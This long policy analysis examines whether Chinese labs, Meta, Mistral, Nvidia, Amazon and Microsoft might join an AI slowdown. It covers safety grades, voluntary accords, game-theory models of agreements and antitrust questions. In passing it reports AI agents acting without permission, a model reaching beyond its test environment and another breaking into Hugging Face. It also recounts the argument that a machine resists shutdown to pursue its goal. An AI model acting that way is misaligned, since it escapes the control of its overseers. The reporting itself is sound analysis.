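The national framework comes from a government committee on cybersecurity standards. Its second version, from September 2025, lists risks that developers should manage, including the loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends measures but sets no penalties. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but does not specify what developers have to test.

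The Seoul commitments are the most demanding. Sixteen developers made them at a summit in May 2024, and Zhipu was the only one from mainland China. Each agreed to decide which severe risks would be intolerable, to publish a framework for managing them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. More than a year later, Zhipu confirmed in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had not published one. Mistral, which also signed, had not either.

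In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance introduced its own commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. They did not promise to stop at any particular level of risk, and without such a promise the commitments are not a form of restraint. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index dismissed the Chinese companies' commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

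Both kinds of promise leave the decision with the company, but the Chinese state could change that quickly. It already approves public AI services one by one, and according to Kanchwala, Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a general AI law. The state could also use a registration system that tests for political content to test for help with weapons. Extending the system to research inside companies would be harder, because inspectors would need to see training that companies now do in private. Whether Chinese developers hold back therefore depends more on the government, which has not yet said what it would require, and less on the opinions of company heads than it does in America.

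### Published tests and safety grades

Chinese companies publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published results to 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results at or before launch, early enough to inform a customer's decision to use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

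These percentages probably make the companies look worse than they are. The count gives a minor variant of an old model the same weight as a flagship, and it includes models from years when hardly anyone published such tests. Companies may also have tested models privately, and the registration system requires some companies to do so. The count also doesn't show how Western developers would do on the same measure.

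The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a direct comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Grades follow the American university scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

| Developer | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
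| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Poor safety practice is common among developers outside the top three, wherever they are based. The top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, average 2.32. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, almost the same as the 0.77 for Meta, SpaceXAI and Mistral. Two of the three Chinese companies scored higher than SpaceXAI, whose head endorsed the slowdown.

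The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which mostly covers tests for harmful answers and how companies handle incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba received a C-, well above Meta, SpaceXAI and Mistral. Chinese regulators are also strictest in this area, so the rules may be working, although DeepSeek is under the same rules and received only a D-. All three failed on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control, an area where Chinese law sets no requirements for them.

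Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. It described a safety team of more than ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking the model into harmful answers. It said it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were uncertain. It also reported a written policy of telling regulators if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no such policy. But Zhipu hasn't published the limit, so outsiders can't judge how useful its policy is.

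Reviewers thought Alibaba was unusually open about its models' tendency to misbehave and had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Their main criticism was that Chinese developers leave catastrophic risk to the government. The Future of Life Institute says that, for highly advanced systems, deferring entirely to official guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

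The index is a limited test of restraint. It rewards disclosure, which may disadvantage companies that report to officials but not to the public. The organisers tried to reduce this bias by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. The index leaves out Moonshot and MiniMax, and its evidence ends on 3 June 2026. The institute also campaigns against racing to superintelligence and counts support for its own statement as an indicator.

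A high grade doesn't mean that a company will pause, either. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company with such a clause can cite the lack of a framework at DeepSeek or Alibaba as a reason not to apply its own rules. Chinese developers could therefore weaken American restraint even if their models don't overtake American ones.

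### Study and work in the West

Personal ties helped to create the founder network, and some Chinese developers have similar ties to Western institutions. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, has the closest ties. Before starting the company, he earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, did research at Google and Facebook, and wrote two well-known papers on language models with American colleagues. Zhou Jingren, who has led much of Alibaba's AI work, studied at Columbia University and worked at Microsoft. Harry Shum, who spoke in Hong Kong, also has a Carnegie Mellon doctorate and once ran Microsoft's AI research.

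Other founders made their careers in China. Liang Wenfeng studied at Zhejiang University and ran an investment fund before founding DeepSeek. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie come from Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began as a research group. Yan Junjie earned his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and worked for SenseTime, a company best known for facial recognition.

The ties run in both directions. Amodei worked at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu in 2014 and 2015, and was a lead author of its paper on Deep Speech 2, a system that recognised both English and Mandarin. Researchers still move between the two countries, as Wu Yonghui did when he left Google for ByteDance.

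These links are weaker than the ones inside the founder network. Yang knows American professors and researchers, but he did not start a company with Altman or spend years arguing with Amodei about safety. A shared education gives two people a common technical language but little evidence about whether the other would keep a promise to slow down. The American lab heads have more of that evidence because they have known each other for years.

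Time in the West also doesn't seem to predict a founder's view of the danger. Zhang Peng, who trained entirely in China, signed the call for a ban, while Yang, who trained partly in America, argued for continuing. These two cases are weak evidence against the idea that concern about AI spreads mainly through American universities.

Politics is also straining existing ties. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who shares his name with the researcher now at Tencent, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said a main reason was that Anthropic had described China as an adversary. Irene Zhang writes that Chinese technologists grew up in an internationalist culture and believed they shared goals with their American colleagues, but that many now think those colleagues are fighting a new Cold War. She finds this view among the people in closest contact with American AI, who would be the natural go-betweens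 in any informal understanding.

### Whether a slowdown protects an American lead

Chinese critics say that Amodei's concern for safety is a way of protecting America's advantage, and their best evidence is his own essay. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the essay, in which he expects chip controls and related measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Guancha adds that, at least in the near term, he wants any global slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, sees a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back.

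In the delay model, the two demands fit together because a longer lead gives the leaders more time for safety work. For China, however, the plan would mean falling further behind so that the Americans could be cautious, so it has little reason to help.

Even an equal speed limit would favour the leader. Suppose that China is L months behind and both countries slow to a fraction r of their normal pace. China then needs

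L / r

months to reach the level the leaders have now. With a lag of six months and both countries at half speed, that is 12 months. A limit on how capable any model may be would work the other way, because the leaders would reach the ceiling and wait there while China caught up. A Chinese negotiator could therefore share every one of Amodei's fears and still have good reason to reject a speed limit.

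The critics also point to Anthropic's financial interests. Global Times notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. It adds that the company had agreed to spend heavily on computing, including more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. It also quotes Liu Dian, an analyst at Fudan University, who argues that testing and audits would burden small competitors more than established companies. Xiao Qian, a governance researcher at Tsinghua whom Stan quotes, notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

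Liu's point is sound, since large companies can usually bear the fixed costs of regulation more easily than small ones. The others show that Anthropic stood to gain, which is weaker evidence that gain was the motive. David Sacks and other Americans have made the same accusation, so it is not unique to Chinese state media.

Later events counted against some of the critics' predictions. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so. But by the end of November, Anthropic had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI had reported a slowdown. Both delays are short, and the evidence for them comes mostly from the companies themselves.

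The experts in Qi's article also argue that Americans who want to slow down and those who reject any moratorium share the aim of containing China. Both camps do want to stay ahead. But if the slowdown the companies asked for were part of a national plan to hold China back, the American government, which controls the chip exports, would presumably support it. Instead, Trump opposed it within a day, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge.

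Irene Zhang thinks Chinese analysts tend to miss how sincerely Americans like Amodei hold their beliefs. They look to company accounts and opinion polls for the real motive, and often mistake an argument for a coordinated plan. When she told a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul that Amodei simply wants democracies to control a powerful technology, the acquaintance could hardly believe he had no other motive.

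Chinese companies have commercial reasons for their position too. In a spring 2026 report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models, and other developers had built more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. A slowdown that limited open weights would threaten that success. Both sides can therefore be accused of self-interest, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The Chinese critics are largely right about the effect of a slowdown. If it were combined with tighter chip controls and worked as Amodei intends, it would leave China further behind than it is now.

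## Meta and other Western developers who disputed the danger

Yann LeCun suspected American lab heads of using fear of AI to protect their own position before Chinese critics did. In October 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a handful of companies in control of AI. He was the best-known scientist to argue that AI does not threaten human survival. Yet in September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted a safety accord that Amodei signed. Meta is therefore a good test of whether a Western developer outside the founder network can come to favour restraint.

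### LeCun's case against existential risk

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom now fear that people could lose control of AI. He told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that such talk was "complete B.S."

LeCun's oldest argument is that intelligence does not bring with it a will to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans want power because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank. They argued that a machine has no such history, so it will not want power merely because it is intelligent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. LeCun replied that this would happen only if engineers gave a powerful robot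 a single goal and no limits, and that they would see the problem in weaker machines first.

He also proposed a design. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that plans with a world model, a learned simulation of how its surroundings respond to its actions. In simplified form, the system considers a sequence of actions a, predicts the resulting situation s(a), and looks for the sequence with the lowest value of

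C(s(a)) + G_1(s(a)) + … + G_m(s(a))

The cost C is low when the task is done, and each guardrail G is high when the actions would, for example, injure someone. Engineers hard-wire the guardrails, so a cleverly worded request can't remove them. Chatbots, by contrast, are trained to avoid harm using examples, which may not cover a new kind of request. This is a serious safety proposal, but it needs guardrails that capture what people mean by harm, and it needs a world model that predicts harm correctly. The leading laboratories also build their main models differently.

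LeCun has long been dismissive of those models. A language model writes one token at a time, and in his lectures he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then still correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, that is 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. He concluded that language models could not be controlled, but he thought them too weak to be dangerous. In May 2024 he wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about machines much smarter than people.

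The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice their errors and go back, and the length of the tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling every few months. This weakens LeCun's broader case as well as the formula. His criticism that language models are uncontrollable gives no reason to slow down if they are also feeble, but it supports Amodei if they are capable.

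LeCun has a better answer to people who want researchers to solve safety in advance. Nobody in 1925 could have made a transatlantic jet safe, because nobody had designed one. Engineers made aircraft reliable over decades by building them, studying their failures and improving them. LeCun expects AI to develop just as gradually. The incidents of 2026 partly fit his account, since they did little damage and companies could learn from them. But this method works only if failures stay small and engineers have time to correct one generation before they build the next. Amodei wants to pace AI development largely to give them that time.

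### Zuckerberg's argument for open release

Zuckerberg shared LeCun's worry about concentrated control, and he had business reasons to act on it. He set out his case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it gained if outside engineers improved them. Meta had also built Facebook's phone apps under Apple's rules, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

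Zuckerberg treated small-scale criminals and hostile states as separate security threats. He argued that large institutions could use open models and their greater computing power to protect themselves from criminals. He thought secrecy would fail against China because spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. Closing American models would then keep them from universities, small companies and allies but not from Beijing. Parrack's doubts about security at the leading laboratories support the premise that weights could be stolen, but the laboratories can improve their security, which would weaken Zuckerberg's argument.

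Mark Zuckerberg never promised to release every model, and in April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible.

### Meta's policies from 2025 to 2026

Meta turned that reservation into a policy on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, when such policies were due. Its Frontier AI Framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk.

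| Risk level | The model's contribution to a catastrophic attack | What Meta promised |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help | Release with suitable safeguards |
| High | Significant help, but not enough to make the attack possible | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | It alone would make the attack possible, and safeguards can't prevent this | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |

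On paper, Meta promised restraint in both training and release for models at the critical level. But the framework did not cover loss of control. The critical level was also hard to reach, because a model had to uniquely enable an attack, and it would not meet that test if a competitor's model could do the same. By 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

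On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published eight days earlier. He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, the law it was meant to help companies follow. Its safety chapter requires developers to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, hold back if a model exceeds that level, report serious incidents to regulators and in most cases admit independent evaluators. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or almost $5 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

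On 30 July, twelve days after the refusal, Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he also wondered whether publishing very large models would mainly help competitors. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that April, and Meta had just spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory to catch up, so it had more to lose by giving its work away.

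LeCun announced on 19 November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to found a company based on world models. He disagreed with Meta about research, since he considered language models a dead end and its new laboratory had committed to them. His departure removed the company's most prominent sceptic of AI danger, but it can't explain Zuckerberg's change of tone, which came almost four months earlier.

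In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its new models, without releasing the weights, but said it hoped to open later versions. On 3 December Raschka ranked Amazon's two-day-old Ergo as the best American open-weight model, so Meta had evidently not released a stronger open-weight model by then. Meta had argued hardest for openness, but its release policy now resembled those of the laboratories it had criticised.

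Zuckerberg continued to make the argument, however. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Amodei then called for mandatory safety tests, and four days after the letter Zuckerberg published a new case for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available.

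### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after the lab heads endorsed a slowdown, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House. They left with a signed safety accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Zuckerberg, who had sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and that Huang gathered support for it. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and government officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, so the story rests on unnamed sources, but there were several, and two newsrooms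 found them separately.

Trump published the document, a page of text and a page of signatures, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new official name for AI. Its other title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, reproduces most of it. Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

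1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and also have to keep models from entering other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
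4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed, along with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

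The accord had no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of its practices, and that OpenAI's internal barriers had not stopped the model that broke into Hugging Face.

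The companies agreed to deadlines in December, after meeting a government task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each signatory agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

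### Agreeing to audits without agreeing to slow down

An audit can show whether a company's controls work, but a company can pass every audit while training as fast as it can. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development, no level of capability at which development must stop and no waiting period before release. Companies have to fix problems promptly, but they may keep training while they do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." In the delay model, signing the accord doesn't change any company's pace.

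The accord nonetheless overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, because any agreement to slow down would need outsiders who can verify it. But the accord's auditors have a narrower job than his embedded evaluators would. They have to assess whether controls operate "as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. They report to the board and have no duty to tell the public or the government. Regular audits could make a later pacing agreement easier to verify by getting companies more used to inspection, but they could also make one less likely if they convince politicians that the problem is under control.

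The signatories described it differently. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start. Zuckerberg also called it a start, but in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) he said its purpose was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". A company can want this kind of quality control without believing that AI might escape human control.

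### What moved Meta

Meta's leaders probably came to take some dangers more seriously. Zuckerberg expressed concern in his July 2025 statement, well before there was any accord to negotiate, and Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. But Meta had refused to sign the European code less than two weeks before Zuckerberg's statement, so concern alone did not make it accept outside rules. Zuckerberg also has not endorsed slower training.

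By early August 2026, Meta had disclosed that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's clause on unintended hacking to such disclosures by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that has just had to report an accident has good reason to show customers that it is in control.

The timing points more strongly to politics. Meta had been in talks with the government since at least early August, when it joined a White House meeting on rules for frontier models (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). By late September the lab heads were calling for a slowdown, Sanders wanted a ban and an election was five weeks away. The accord let Republicans respond to public alarm without passing a law or slowing development. It began with a conversation with a Speaker who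 opposed any moratorium, which fits that purpose well.

Mentat's *Killed by three phone calls* claims that Zuckerberg had also worked against a stronger measure, an executive order on government safety reviews of frontier models. It says that he, Musk and David Sacks each phoned Trump the night before Trump was due to sign it, and that Trump dropped it. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review might become mandatory. Mentat is an anonymous digest and deserves little weight. If the story is true, Zuckerberg preferred auditors chosen by companies to reviewers chosen by the government, although his own accord allows for later legislation.

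The weakness of the text best explains Meta's change of position. Meta turned down a code tied to a law with heavy fines, then wrote a pledge with no fines, no public reporting and no limits on capability. Because Zuckerberg set the terms, Meta could agree to them without giving up its objections to outside rules. Meta may also have changed its mind about the danger, which became more visible between July 2025 and September 2026, but nothing it agreed to required that. The role of commercial interest is harder to isolate because nearly everything Meta did also suited its business. Closing Muse protected an expensive investment, and the accord promised more trust from customers at little cost.

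### Mistral, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft

Which companies signed which text is a poor guide to how cautious they are.

| Company | EU code of practice (August 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Attended, but did not sign |
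| Mistral | Signed | Did not sign |

The companies outside the founder network that signed the stronger European text did not sign the weaker American accord. Amazon and Microsoft had also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so their absence from the American accord is not evidence that they reject audits. It shows only that the accord does not yet cover the whole industry, even in the United States.

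Nvidia has disputed the danger most openly. Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. At the White House lunch, he pressed Amodei about his warnings, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). He then signed the same accord as Amodei and told reporters that safety and innovation do not conflict. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers trained more slowly, but an audit costs it almost nothing, and an accord that reassures the public protects demand.

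Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has compared talk of artificial general intelligence to religion. In July 2025 he joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act by two years. Mistral signed the code of practice later that month. Since September 2026 the company has not acted as if it accepted the case for restraint. It published the weights of its largest model six weeks after the lab heads' call.

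Amazon's position is mixed. It earns money from Anthropic's models and published its own framework for frontier risks in February 2025, but it released Ergo's weights two months after the White House lunch. Bezos is its executive chairman, not its chief executive, which may be one reason he did not sign on its behalf.

Microsoft is closer to the founder network than the other three. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. He said in December 2025 that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape its control. That commitment goes further than the accord, but he did not say how Microsoft would recognise such a system or who would check.

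### The charge of regulatory capture

The charge of regulatory capture draws on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. One way regulation can do this is by imposing fixed costs. If tests and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of its revenue on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

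Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic since October 2025, when he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge is understandable, because Anthropic already works with outside evaluators and a law requiring them would cost it less than its competitors. Mandatory tests before release would also burden open-weight developers most, since they can't fix a model after publishing it.

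But the charge fits some proposals better than others. A long wait between training a model and using it for research would restrict the leading developers most, because they have the most to gain from AI that improves AI. Sacks also suspected an election stunt, which fits badly with Anthropic announcing its six-week training delay about four weeks after the election. The delay is a small sacrifice, but a larger one than a company needs to make for appearances.

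In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was not worried enough to put off selling its shares to the public. While Sacks concludes that the government should regulate less, Karpf wants it to regulate more and to hold companies liable for the harm they do.

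Karpf mainly criticizes the idea of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

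This objection is stronger against the White House accord, under which each company picks its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs a cybersecurity assessment firm, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect accounting firms that audit listed companies, but there is no equivalent for AI auditors.

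Sacks welcomed the accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". But Meta, one of the companies the rules would restrain, drafted them, and the signatories choose their own inspectors. The accord places no duties on companies that haven't signed, so it doesn't shut out small competitors, contrary to what Stigler's theory would predict. It may instead protect all the large developers, inside and outside the founder network, from rules written by others.

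## Ways of bringing outside developers into an agreement

The White House accord covers six American companies and does not require any of them to slow down. Getting Moonshot, Mistral or Amazon to slow down as well would require another approach. Companies can make promises to one another, governments can pass laws or sign agreements, and countries that control chips or large markets can put pressure on the rest. Scientists can do preparatory work for all of these. Most of these approaches work only if someone can check what a developer is doing.

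### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that fears losing its place can promise to hold back only if certain competitors do the same. In a commentary on Amodei's first essay, Stephen Downes reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider debate. An outside developer could sign a conditional promise at little risk, because it would not have to hold back until its competitors had signed too, but no leading Chinese developer has offered one.

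In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett showed why such groups tend to stay small. He asked how many countries would join a pollution treaty that no higher authority could enforce. A simple version of his model fits AI developers. Each developer chooses an amount of restraint, q. It gains a benefit equal to everyone's total restraint and loses q²/2 from its own. A developer acting alone chooses q = 1. If k developers sign an agreement and do what is best for the group, each chooses q = k.

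Suppose four developers have signed and one considers leaving. If it stays, the four together supply 16 units of restraint. If it leaves, the other three cut back to three units each and it supplies one, for a total of ten. It would lose six units of safety but save 7.5 in costs, so it leaves. In a group of three, a member that leaves loses four and saves four, so the third member is just willing to stay. The agreement therefore stops at three members, whether the industry has four developers or 40.

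In an industry of four, three members achieve 67% of what full cooperation would add. In an industry of ten, three members achieve only 12%, and the seven outsiders do better than the members. Barrett's general result is that a large voluntary agreement can last only when full cooperation would add little. When it would add a lot, members hold back a lot, which makes it attractive to stay outside and benefit from their restraint. The number three depends on the cost formula and is not a forecast for AI. Staying outside is probably more tempting in AI than in the model, because an outsider can also take the members' customers.

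Making an agreement conditional on every developer joining may not keep them all in, because the threat to abandon it if one leaves is hard to believe. Suppose ten developers promise restraint only if all ten join. If they believed the threat, everyone would stay, since leaving would end the agreement. But once one developer had left, the other nine would each get 41.5 units by carrying on without it and only 9.5 by giving up. They would be tempted to carry on, and the one that left would then get 81.5, compared with 50 if it had stayed.

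The threat is more believable when restraint is useless unless everybody takes part. Withholding a dangerous model's weights comes close to this, since a single release by any developer defeats the purpose. Even then, developers would have to know where the danger begins, and they have not agreed on the level of capability that makes a model too dangerous. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people play a game for real money. Groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a shared loss usually contributed enough, while groups that knew only a range almost always fell short.

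### The antitrust suit

Conditional promises also create a legal problem. On 18 September 2026, six days after the lab heads endorsed a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for it amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

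American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and an agreement to launch products later is an obvious candidate. The subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Three brief public replies to an essay look like weak evidence, because each company could have had its own reasons to agree with the essay. A promise that takes effect only when named competitors make the same promise would be much stronger evidence, since each company would be trading its restraint for the others'.

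A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap work would endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to the Associated Press, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test methods or accident reports, but it would give them much less protection if they agreed on a training speed.

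A law avoids the difficulty because, if Congress orders every developer to wait 60 days, the companies don't have to agree among themselves. They may also campaign for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying by competitors since 1961. The law would also cover American companies that never wanted to join, which would reduce the free-riding in Barrett's model.

### Amodei's five principles for a federal law

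By 2026 Amodei considered the laws that safety advocates had won so far inadequate. Amodei wrote that they had mostly asked for transparency, chip controls and data on jobs, because few politicians would accept more. His November essay outlines a stricter federal law. Parekh summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks every time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
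2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test models, and can block both a release and training inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company, as in the first step of Amodei's September plan.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits before using a much more capable model to build the next one. It may still use the model for safety and security work.
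5. **Pacing.** Once models reach set levels of capability, a company can't train or deploy them without matching progress in safety and security.

The speed limit is the principle that most needs a law. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic waits 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends because of pressure from investors and competitors. An example of that pressure came the day before Amodei's essay appeared, when Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If a law required every American laboratory to wait, none would lose ground to another by waiting.

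Outside developers in the United States would gain the same assurance, but the law would apply to them only if they counted as near the frontier. According to Raschka's figures for 3 December, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier. A six-month limit would just include it, and a three-month limit would exempt it along with almost every other open-weight model. The longer limit would burden more companies that pose little danger, while the shorter one would let a follower publish what a leader had to hold back a few months earlier.

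Companies could also weaken the law by choosing friendly inspectors, as Karpf and Desai feared. Anthropic proposed a remedy in its June 2026 policy framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have six months to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would keep them from choosing a lenient one. The framework also includes penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers.

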